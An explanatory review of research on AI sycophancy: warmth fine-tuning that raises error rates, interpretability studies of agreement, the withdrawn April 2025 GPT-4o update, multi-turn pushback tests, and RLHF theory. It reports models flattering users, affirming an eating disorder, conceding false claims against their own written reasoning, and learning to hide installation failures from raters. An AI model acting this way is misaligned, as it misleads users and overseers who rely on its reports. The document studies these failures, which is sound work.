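Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on direct, concise and unemotional "cold" versions of the same conversations. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 points below, depending on the model and the type of message. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the comparisons. GPT-4o had produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so any factual mistakes introduced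 when the replies were made warm would probably have remained in the cold versions. The warm models are therefore unlikely to have made more errors just because their training data contained mistakes.

However, the cold style isn't a neutral baseline, because cold training cut Llama-70b's errors on plain questions by about 7 points. Directness may itself improve accuracy, which could hide some damage from the fine-tuning. The researchers accept that the two styles may differ in more than warmth, and write that warmth "probably" causes the loss of accuracy. The claim is stronger in the press release, which lists "Warmth itself is the cause" among its findings. Mistral-Small, which had the largest gap on plain questions, had no cold version.

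Answer length explains little of the increase in errors. Warm answers averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original answers, and longer answers were slightly more likely to be right. Adjusting for length reduced the average increase only from 7.43 to 6.99 percentage points.

The warm models mostly kept their general ability. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed within about 3 points of the original models' scores, except that Llama-8b fell from 63.8% to 55.2% on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so weaker safety training doesn't explain their errors.

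Finally, the researchers instructed unmodified models in writing to be warm. The effect was weaker and less consistent. In the preprint's tables, the instruction raised Qwen-32b's error rate by 4.1 percentage points on plain questions and by 9.3 when the user stated a false belief. Llama-70b's error rate fell by 4.4 points on plain questions and rose mainly when an angry or sad user also stated a false belief.

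### A comparison with no change of tone

In October, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added the missing control, a model trained on the same conversations with their original wording, in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They drew 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on either the original replies or warm rewrites. Accuracy on the trivia, misconception and medical tests fell by an average of 6.3 points after training on the original replies and 5.9 points after training on the warm ones, so warmth did not add to the average loss in these models. The researchers attribute the loss to the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual tests.

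This objection to the *Nature* result is serious for small models but weaker for large ones. Shi and colleagues used different training settings and about ten times as many conversations, and their tone-neutral training did broader damage, cutting mathematics scores by 14 points in one model and 27 in another. In the *Nature* study, mathematics scores hardly changed, and cold training on the same conversations did little or no harm to three larger models. Its smallest model, Llama-8b, was also the one that lost general knowledge. Neither team gave the original five models tone-neutral training with the original settings, which would test the objection directly.

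### Training for warmth and accuracy together

Shi and colleagues then tried to avoid the loss by changing the training data. They assembled 4,803 examples that were more like the tests, including some from the tests' own training questions, and again had GPT-4o write warm answers. Accuracy on the same three tests fell by less than 1 point on average. Training data that more closely resembles the tests can therefore prevent most of the loss, even when every answer is warm.

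It didn't protect honesty, though, as the three models' scores on the honesty test MASK fell by 23, 9 and 13 points. A second version of the data used a warm tone only for emotional support, and a direct, firm or professional one elsewhere. All three models scored 7 to 29 points higher on MASK with this version than with the all-warm one, but two still scored lower than they had before training. This suggests that uniform warmth reduces honesty, but the mixed version also included firm corrections of users' mistakes, which may have helped more than the reduced warmth did.

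The models that kept their accuracy may also have gained less warmth. In one test, GPT-4o scored the empathy of replies to people seeking counselling from 1 to 5. The better-matched warm data raised two models' scores by only 0.14 and 0.09 and lowered the third's by 0.39, while the warm conversations had raised the first two by 0.81 and 0.94. Other automatic measures of empathy showed more consistent gains from the better-matched data, so it isn't clear how much less warmth the models gained.

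Instructing a model to be warm can also lower its measured accuracy. In the *Nature* study, GPT-4o-mini's trivia score fell from 73.2% to 62.0% when it was told to be warm, though the scoring required an exact match and may have penalised chattier wording. When told to reserve warmth for emotional messages, it scored 74.6%, but its empathy score was then lower than when it was simply told to be accurate and concise.

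One small experiment rewarded warmth directly. It used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with another model scoring its replies mainly for empathy. Empathy rose from 3.59 to 3.92, trivia accuracy fell from 35% to 29%, and the MASK score fell from 26% to 20%. Scores for misconceptions, medicine and mathematics held steady or rose slightly. This method is closer to RLHF than the *Nature* experiment, but it was a single run with an AI judge and no comparison run with a different reward. The MASK drop is about 8 questions out of 125 and could be due to chance.

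### Lost knowledge or unspoken knowledge

A warm model that gives a wrong answer might have lost the fact, or it might retain the fact but fail to state it. Warm models kept their MMLU scores, which favours the second explanation. An MMLU answer is a single letter, which leaves no room for a friendly manner, while the tests on which errors rose asked for free text. This evidence is indirect because MMLU and the free-text tests cover different facts. Agreement with the user can't explain all the errors, since warm models also did worse on plain questions where the user had expressed no view.

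Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible sources for the link between warmth and error. Human-written text may contain many exchanges in which a kind speaker avoids the truth, or earlier preference training may have taught the models to favor harmony over accuracy. All five models had already been post-trained as assistants, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Repeating the warmth training on base models would help, because they haven't had preference training.

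Researchers can look more directly for knowledge that a model doesn't express by reading its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. The studies below examined models that hadn't been retrained for warmth, so they provide evidence about agreement with false claims but not about warmth itself.

### When the right answer never forms

A language model processes text through a sequence of layers. Each layer adds to an internal state, and the model uses the final state to produce the next word. A technique called the logit lens applies this output step to the state at an earlier layer, which shows the answer the model would give if it stopped there.

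*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions to which a user had added a wrong opinion. On average, the models' answers matched the user's opinion 63.7% of the time. This rate changed by at most 4.4 points when the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert. In a Llama model with 32 layers, the early layers favoured no answer. At around layers 16 to 19, the model began to favour the user's answer if the prompt included an opinion, and the correct answer if it didn't. The model never developed a strong preference for the correct answer when the prompt included an opinion.

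The word "overridden" is therefore slightly misleading, because these readings don't show a correct answer forming and then being replaced. The researchers also used activation patching, copying the internal state from a run without the opinion into a run with it, and agreement fell by 36%. But they did this at the last layer, where the answer is nearly finished, so the experiment provides little evidence about where the opinion took effect.

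Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, located the source of sycophantic agreement more precisely. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly alone and wrongly once the user gave a wrong opinion, so lack of knowledge can't explain the errors. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found by patching that the opinion began to affect the result at about layer 12, while the model retrieved an answer only from layer 17 onwards. The logit lens misses the earlier effect because the opinion isn't yet in a form that the output step can decode.

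A small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another, brought in the user's opinion. Disabling them removed most of the model's agreement with the user and hardly affected accuracy on plain questions. The later heads that normally retrieve the correct answer carried the user's answer instead. The model answered correctly when the opinion was absent, but when it was present, the model doesn't seem to have retrieved the correct answer and then suppressed it. When a user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the answer the model had already given, which is closer to the ordinary idea of knowing something and not saying it.

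### When the error registers anyway

A model might also represent the user's claim as false without retrieving the right answer. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for signs of this in twelve open models. He ranked attention heads twice, once by how differently they responded to true and false statements and once by how differently they responded to users with right and wrong opinions. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same in both rankings, whereas chance would give about one shared head per model.

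In the smallest Gemma model, disabling the shared heads raised agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging statements stayed at about 70%. This suggests that the heads normally help the model resist a mistaken user. Disabling them gives stronger evidence than only reading their signal, which can show that information is present but not that the model uses it. In the 70-billion-parameter models, disabling the heads didn't have this effect. Pandey attributes this to backup components, and other interventions on the same signal did change behaviour.

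His title claims more than his method can show. He grouped prompts by whether the user was right, not by whether the model agreed. Since that Gemma model normally resisted 72% of the false beliefs, much of the signal could come from prompts where it didn't agree. Detectors trained on the sycophancy signal recognised false statements only moderately well in the four models he reports, and in the weakest they were not far above chance. To show that a model registers an error and agrees anyway, researchers would need to find the signal in the answers where it agreed. The shop experiment came closer by measuring belief and claim for the same product, though it relied on asking the model for its belief instead of reading its activations.

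The signal does seem to be separate from the behaviour. Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same base model as Llama 3.1 70B but newer post-training, agreed with false beliefs 3.5% of the time, compared with 39% for Llama 3.1. The share of top heads common to both rankings fell only from 79% to 71%.

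## User feedback in a deployed product: GPT-4o in April 2025 and what followed

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that when one user posed as someone with an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger pangs, ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the model "glazes too much", meaning that it praises users too much (Axios, *AI sycophancy*, 2025).

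ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post from 29 April, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from OpenAI's longer post of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

### One more reward signal

For each update to GPT-4o, OpenAI tested many small changes to the training separately, then combined them in one model. As is usual, the model was trained first on supervised examples and then with reinforcement learning. The reward was based on several signals, such as whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked it, and whether it followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour.

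The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes the clicks probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

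OpenAI's post doesn't give the weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 lower than a frank one on the main signal and 1 point higher on clicks. If clicks make up a fifth of the total weight, the flattering answer's combined reward is 0.2 lower. With β = 8, a model that starts by flattering users 10% of the time ends at about 2%. If clicks make up two-fifths of the weight, the flattering answer's combined reward is 0.1 higher, and the rate rises to about 20%. Two changes that each moved a fifth of the weight to signals like this would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would increase flattery.

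Clicks also differ from paid raters' comparisons because the user judges a single answer and has usually written the prompt. Shapira and colleagues suspect that ratings from the person who wrote the prompt produce the most sycophancy.

It isn't clear how new it was for OpenAI to train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In a blog post also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison was surprised that OpenAI had collected them for years but apparently not trained on them this way before. But OpenAI's first post describes this feedback as an ordinary part of how it shapes its models.

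### Tests that favoured the worse model

Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which used fixed sets of prompts to test personality and abilities such as maths and coding, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and the users who got it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users.

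Some of the expert testers who talked to the model at length said that it "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for. OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a sycophancy test either, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the model.

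The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because its metrics also included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A model that had learned to earn approval with flattery would therefore look like an improvement.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. It started restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April and finished about 24 hours later. OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results look good.

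User approval therefore diverged from model quality in a real product, and the worse version did better on OpenAI's own metrics. Calling it worse is partly a judgement, since the A/B users liked the update and the people who complained weren't a random sample. But the model encouraged dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy.

The cause is less certain. The rollback suggests that something in the update was responsible, but because it reversed every change at once, it doesn't show whether the new user feedback signal was the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment", and its post doesn't compare versions trained with and without that signal, so outsiders have to rely on the company's account.

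Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI said memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Researchers at MIT and Penn State later found such an effect in other models. Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* describes how they tested five models using two weeks of conversations from 38 people. Zewe's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that, over long conversations, stored details about a user often made a model more agreeable or more likely to mirror that person's views.

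### A testing fault or a predictable result

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* attributes GPT-4o's flattery to "lapses in quality control". OpenAI's account largely supports this. Earlier versions of GPT-4o had also gone through reinforcement learning with several reward signals, and OpenAI says the main signal had limited sycophancy. On this view, weighting the signals better and testing for sycophancy would have prevented the episode.

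Others see it as the expected result of optimising for approval. Simanaitis (2026) quotes a July letter to *Science* from Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, who calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of such training. Sharma and colleagues had linked sycophancy to human ratings in 2023. In experiments published after the episode, Cheng and colleagues found that people rated a flattering chatbot more highly.

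The two readings are compatible, since the direction of the error was predictable but its size depended on the weights and on what OpenAI chose to test. They differ more in what they imply for later models, because a one-off fault only has to be fixed once, while a standing incentive will keep pushing new models toward the same error.

Events that summer gave some support to each. Eisikovits and Turner recount in *AI chatbots can prioritize flattery over facts* that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many subscribers missed the older model's warm, agreeable tone, and OpenAI restored access to it. OpenAI also made GPT-5 friendlier, with touches such as "Good question". Demand for a more pleasing model had returned within months, but this time OpenAI had a test for sycophancy. Its announcement, which a user quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, reported that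 internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy".

Public leaderboards that rank models by users' votes have a similar weakness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena users more often preferred the more validating answer when they made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. A developer that tunes a model to climb such a ranking could therefore reward the same behaviour that OpenAI rewarded by training on users' clicks.

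### Sycophancy scores since GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists reduced sycophancy among the model's main advances. In the passage quoted by *GPT-5s Are Alive*, OpenAI reports testing the models on fixed messages resembling ordinary use. The sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main, the model that answers without extended reasoning. In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The baseline was that summer's GPT-4o, after the April update had been withdrawn, so the withdrawal doesn't explain the drop.

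Anthropic reported a similar improvement later in 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70–85% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1 on Petri, Anthropic's automated test. The two companies used different tests, so the figures can't be used to compare how much their models flatter. The figures also cover only the behaviour that each company's test counts as sycophancy. *GPT-5s Are Alive* warns that training against obvious flattery may teach a model to flatter users in ways they don't notice.

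Independent results from the same period were less reassuring. One team gave models subtly false theorems to prove and counted how often the models produced a proof instead of pointing out the mistake. The rate ranged from 29% for GPT-5 to 70% for DeepSeek-V3.1, according to Particle.news' *Study Finds AI Chatbots Are 50% More Sycophantic Than Humans*. Telling the models to check the theorem first lowered the rate, by 34% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

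*AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more* (Gubailovsky, November 2026, in Russian) describes a Stanford study that followed known weaknesses of language models over several years. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three had become worse, including the tendency to agree with the user. This conflicts with the companies' figures only if the tests measure the same behaviour, since a model can praise people less in ordinary chats and still give way when they argue.

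### A few rounds of pushback

Some older results no longer describe the leading models. In Sharma and colleagues' 2023 tests, assistants often changed their answers after a single "Are you sure?" TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes a similar test that the technology journalist Mikah Sargent ran in November 2026 on GPT-6, with its reasoning setting on high. He asked for the capital of Australia and whether 51 is a prime number. GPT-6 kept both answers after he pushed back three times on each, finally saying that he was frustrated and that the model should admit he was right.

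Two easy questions can't establish a rate. GPT-6 was also less steady on a matter of judgement. When Sargent asked which of two friends was more in the wrong over a missed birthday dinner, it blamed the same one whichever friend Sargent claimed to be. But after the blamed friend objected twice without adding any facts about the dinner, it weakened its verdict to "only slightly".

A larger test, by UNESCO and University College London, covered climate science. Researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise and fabricated evidence. Every model changed at least some of its correct answers, and about eight in ten of those changes came at the first disagreement, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). That figure leaves out the answers models kept, so it doesn't measure how often they changed correct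 answers.

The wording of a challenge also affects the result. "Are you sure?" expresses only doubt, while "I'm pretty sure it's Sydney" also supplies a wrong answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated the two and found that, for short factual questions, the stated answer accounted for almost all of the effect. A test that never names an alternative may therefore make a model look harder to sway than it is.

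The quality of a user's argument only partly explains why models concede. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models were generally more likely to accept a rebuttal when a user made it in conversation than when asked to judge it as a neutral third party. Casual, assertive objections sometimes worked better than detailed reasoning.

### Up to 25 turns

In autumn 2026, researchers from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M University presented evidence at EMNLP, a major language technology conference, that enough pushback can get a chatbot to repeat an obvious falsehood, such as that the Earth is flat. TWiT reports that, according to the university, AI companies have made substantial changes since the study.

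*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a September preprint from the same two universities, gives detailed results for more recent models. The researchers had a language model play a user who is confidently mistaken and never concedes. Conversations began with either one of 100 questions that assumed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road, or one of 100 requests for advice that assumed a stereotype. After each reply, the simulated user chose one of 24 tactics, such as "everybody knows this", and wrote a new one-sentence challenge. The conversation ended after 25 turns, or earlier if the model being tested asserted the false claim or stereotype as its own unqualified view, which the researchers call a collapse.

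| Model | False claims: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

Lack of knowledge explains little of this, since the four models initially gave the correct position on 92–98% of the false-claim questions and all of the stereotype ones. A five-turn test would have missed most of GPT-5.6 Terra's collapses on false claims and all of those on stereotypes. Tang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that models resist stereotypes better because safety training penalises endorsing them, while no equivalent training teaches models to defend facts.

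Few real users would argue for 24 rounds with a fresh objection each time, so the rates measure resistance to determined pressure, not the risk in an ordinary chat. The rates also depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 50% of false claims by turn 5 with the adaptive user, but on only 20% with an older test's fixed script. Claude Sonnet 5 also played the user and judged the replies, which could have biased its own results. A human checker agreed with its verdicts on 88 of 100 sampled turns.

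Emotional appeals were the most effective tactic, with models weakening their position on 44.3% of the turns that used one, compared with 20–26% for other kinds of challenge. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have used emotional appeals more often when a model was already weakening its position. Still, Ibrahim and colleagues similarly found that sad messages widened the accuracy gap between warm models and the original versions.

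Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, so Tang and colleagues could check whether the correct position still appeared there when a model collapsed. It did in 50% to 89% of the collapses they examined, depending on the model and the type of question. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro's written reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply omitted the note.

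Tang and colleagues conclude that the model "chooses to please a user". The traffic-light example supports this. The percentages alone are weaker evidence, because the model had usually stated the correct position earlier in the conversation and could mention it in its reasoning without still treating it as true.

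## Is the cost built into human feedback, or does it depend on how feedback is collected?

Critics who call RLHF's loss of accuracy structural can mean that raters lack the information to reward accurate answers, that people want more than the truth, or that companies profit from approval. These claims are independent. Well-informed raters might still prefer comforting answers, and a company with perfectly accurate ratings might still choose to sell a model that flatters users.

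### What the rater can't see

Suppose a user asks two models with web access whether the local pharmacy has a medicine in stock. One checks the pharmacy's website and replies that it does, and the other gives the same reply without checking. A rater who reads only the replies can't tell the models apart, so both earn the same reward. If the second model also invents a detail, such as "four boxes left", its reply looks more thorough and may score higher. Collecting more of these ratings wouldn't correct the problem, because raters still couldn't see whether the model had checked.

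*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalises this argument. Let s be everything that happened, including the steps the rater never sees, and let G(s) be its true value. The rater sees part of s, forms a belief about what probably happened, and gives a score, G_obs(s), equal to the average of G under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF learns G_obs, and the policy then maximises G_obs instead of G.

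The rater can err in either direction:

overestimation error = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation error = max(0, G − G_obs)

Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, both by comparison with the truly best policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if raters overestimate it more, on average, and it also looks better to them. It shows overjustification if raters underestimate it less but its true value is lower, because it gives up something useful to make a good impression. In their example of overjustification, a PhD student spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

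They prove that if no policy is both truly best and best-looking to the rater, the policy that RLHF favours must show at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. G_obs minus G equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. RLHF's policy has a higher average G_obs and a lower average G than the truly best policy, so the average gap between G_obs and G is larger. RLHF's policy must therefore have more overestimation or less underestimation, on average, than the truly best policy.

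In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can skip a difficult component, try to install it normally, or try with error messages switched off. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether error messages are on or off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that success is worth 6 points, skipping 0, a visible failure −2 and a hidden failure −4, and that half of all attempts fail. A normal attempt is then worth 2 points on average, and an attempt with error messages off is worth 1.

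If the log doesn't mention the component, the rater has to guess whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure. A trusting rater who thinks a hidden failure is 25% likely scores this log at −1. Hiding errors then earns an average of 2.5, more than the 2 for the honest attempt, so training teaches the assistant to hide them. A rater who sees the same log but thinks a hidden failure is 75% likely scores it at −3. Hiding errors then earns an average of only 1.5, less than the honest attempt. In Lang and colleagues' simulations of this example, the assistant's behaviour switched at exactly the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

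The result therefore depends on both what raters see and what they believe. If a rater knew exactly how the model behaves and reasoned perfectly, the errors would cancel out on average, though no real rater could do this. A rater can also be too sceptical, and in another of the paper's examples such a rater teaches the assistant to produce long logs that nobody wants.

A developer who knew what raters believe when they see each log could build those beliefs into the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small cases with a simulated rater. It produced the truly best policy in three of them, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. Ordinary RLHF produced it in none. In the software example, more comparisons can't reveal whether the rater would mind a successful installation with errors switched off, because it looks identical to a normal one. For real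 tasks, nobody can write down what every rater believes about everything hidden from them.

Showing raters more is usually easier. In the simulated shop, doing so during training left real buyers much more satisfied once they knew what they had bought. The theorem holds no matter how much raters can see, but developers can often let them see more.

### Which limits are fundamental

Some answers are too hard for any available rater to check, however much information the developer provides. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call a problem fundamental if fully solving it would take a method that is no longer RLHF, and tractable if better RLHF could deal with it. One problem they class as fundamental is that people judge difficult work badly even with full information and plenty of time. In one experiment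 they cite, people checking summaries with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors. Others are that models can mislead raters, that a limited budget forces a choice between more ratings and better ones, and that optimisation exploits flaws in the reward model.

However, they call several very similar problems tractable, including raters who see only part of what happened, raters who make careless mistakes, and raters with biases that a model can pander to. They introduce sycophancy under rater biases, but also discuss it under misled raters, which they class as a fundamental problem. They describe the boundary between tractable and fundamental problems as soft, and wrote in 2023 that it was unclear how much of the problem RLHF caused.

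The format of the feedback also imposes a limit, because a comparison records which answer the rater preferred but not by how much. In one example, the first option is always worth 1 to the rater. The second is worth 10, but the rater notices its value only 40% of the time and otherwise values it at 0. The rater therefore values the second option at 4 on average, yet it loses 60% of comparisons. An answer with an important but easily missed correction could lose in the same way. Asking raters for scores would capture the size of the difference, but people are less consistent when they give scores.

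By this definition, a fundamental limit applies to a training method and not necessarily to the finished chatbot. For example, a developer who rewards code for passing tests has stopped using RLHF for that part of the training, but can still use human ratings to shape how the chatbot explains the code. Most everyday factual questions are tractable under this definition because raters can check the answers. A rater with a medical reference, for instance, can find out in a minute that antibiotics don't cure colds. The limit matters more as models do more work that few people could check, such as long proofs or legal analyses.

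### Wanting more than the truth

Even if raters knew enough that no answer could mislead them, their choices would still reflect everything they value, which includes reassurance and agreement as well as truth.

If raters give 1 point for truth and 1.5 for comfort, a blunt true answer scores 1 and a comforting false one scores 1.5, so the false answer wins 62% of comparisons even though every rater knows it is false. An answer that is both true and comforting scores 2.5 and beats the false one 73% of the time. Wanting both truth and comfort therefore leads to falsehood only if the model can't find a comforting true answer, or if the truth is too unwelcome for one to exist. For example, there may be no comforting true answer for a person who asks whether their business plan will work when it won't.

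It is hard to know how strongly people prefer comforting answers, because most studies don't separate that preference from a failure to notice when an answer is false or flattering. People who used a sycophantic chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated it higher, but few of them noticed that it was flattering them. The buyers in the shop experiment rated the less honest assistant lower only after they learned what they had bought. That suggests many of them wanted the truth but couldn't recognise it, though a false answer offers little comfort when the product doesn't do its job.

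Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, offer evidence that people's liking for flattery has limits. They gave 1,500 people a series of decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as dividing money or forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and then decided alone, after a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or after a chat with one told to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning, and the more sycophantic version was 59 points more likely. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also less willing to use it again, though the evidence for that is weaker (p < 0.10).

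The two results are compatible if people like some agreement but not too much. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with an anti-sycophantic one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with a more agreeable one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to the level of agreement users like best. Their tasks were also mostly impersonal, and someone describing a quarrel with a partner may want more support than someone choosing investments.

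Sycophantic advice was still useful. People who started out leaning in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to the ordinary chatbot than people who decided alone, although 82% of the 249 experts surveyed had predicted that it would drive them apart. The advice also made people more accurate on tasks with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some bias and allow for it.

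Developers can also avoid part of the problem by asking raters which answer contains fewer errors, rather than which they prefer. Both are forms of human feedback, but a preference reflects everything raters want from an answer, including comfort, while a count of errors is a judgement about the facts. A developer who collects only preferences has therefore chosen to reward comfort as well as accuracy. Asking about errors helps only if raters can find them.

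### Yes men and market pressure

The economist Prendergast studied a similar problem in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), which analyses firms that reward workers according to a supervisor's opinion of their work. Workers then gain by agreeing with what the supervisor already thinks. The firm doesn't want this conformity, but it results from the same reward that motivates effort. Prendergast shows that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay altogether so that its workers stay honest. The incentive to conform also makes the firm less efficient and tends to centralise its decisions.

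In RLHF, the rater is like the supervisor, and the optimisation pressure, β, is like incentive pay. Raising β improves whatever raters can judge well, but it also makes the model more sycophantic if raters prefer agreement. Lowering β, like dropping incentive pay, limits sycophancy but gives up some of the other improvements.

The comparison has limits. An employee usually has to guess what the boss thinks, whereas chatbot users often state their opinion in the prompt. More importantly, Prendergast's firm wants honest reports but has trouble getting them, while a chatbot company may profit from approval even if it comes from flattery. Better raters wouldn't remove that incentive. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to make models less sycophantic because users prefer and trust sycophantic ones.

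If competition for users steadily rewarded flattery, newer models should be more sycophantic than older ones. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages from their experiment to 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend. The chatbot they had deliberately made sycophantic was far more so than the models on the market. But they measured only the first reply, so they would have missed models that become sycophantic later in a conversation. The lack of an upward trend could also mean that companies had already found the level of flattery that users like.

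OpenAI's behaviour in 2025 shows that commercial pressure can work both for and against flattery. The company restored GPT-4o after subscribers complained about losing it, but it had earlier withdrawn the April update, even though users in its own test had seemed to like it. Public embarrassment can hurt a company more than extra approval helps it.

### Evidence that the direction can change

In Shapira and colleagues' theory, sycophancy is not built into preference training, which can push models towards or away from it depending on the sign of a bias that developers can measure. The public reward models they tested favoured correction on most prompts.

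*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* most clearly shows that the data can reverse the direction of the effect. When a user challenged a correct answer, OLMo 3 dropped it 12% of the time before the preference stage and 32% of the time after it. In about half of the preference data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer, and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. No human or AI judge compared these answers, because the larger model was assumed to write better. The larger model was also 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to give in to a challenge.

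The rate reached 35% when the researchers trained on that half alone. When they kept the prompts, answers and training method the same but swapped the labels, so that the tiny model's answers counted as preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving in explained about three-quarters of the variation in the trained models.

Swapping the labels isn't a practical remedy because it teaches a model to prefer the answers of a much weaker one. The experiment can't show what better human raters would achieve, but it shows that the same method can increase this kind of sycophancy or nearly eliminate it, and that removing human raters doesn't prevent it. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 training examples contained a user correcting a fact, and none of them rewarded a model for wrongly giving in, so a developer searching the data for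 flattery would have found almost nothing to remove.

The evidence about human raters is less direct. In the corrected reading experiment, accuracy rose under a reward learned from human votes once both models could see the story. Chatbot Arena's voters, who judge answers to their own prompts, favoured validation of invalid moral or interpersonal claims much more than Community Alignment's raters did. These results fit the view that better information and independent raters can change the direction of the effect. However, neither study trained two models that differed only in whether their human raters were informed.

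### Sycophancy before human feedback

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that models can be sycophantic before any training on human ratings, which would mean that ratings aren't the whole cause. The researchers gave models a short biography of a user with stated opinions and a question with two possible answers, then checked whether the models chose the one the user would favour. Large models usually did, and the rate was similar with any amount of reinforcement learning, including none. The researchers suggested that models learn this from online discussions, where people often talk to others who share their views.

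The finding puzzled the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, because a base model predicts text and nothing in the prompt showed that this assistant would agree with this user. *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size* (nostalgebraist, 2023) reports that OpenAI's base model davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time on Anthropic's questions about language technology research, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Larger base models were no more sycophantic than smaller ones, but two of OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models were clearly sycophantic.

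Perez suggested that the two teams had calculated their scores differently, but nostalgebraist repeated the analysis with Perez's method and got very similar results. A reader then noticed that the prompt lacked a phrase Anthropic had used, "I believe the best answer is". Adding it moved davinci to 56.7% and a newer base model from 53.5% to 52.6%. Another reader wondered whether Anthropic's starting model had already learned to imitate a helpful assistant, though Perez had earlier denied this. The disagreement remained unresolved, and it may have reflected only differences between the companies' models.

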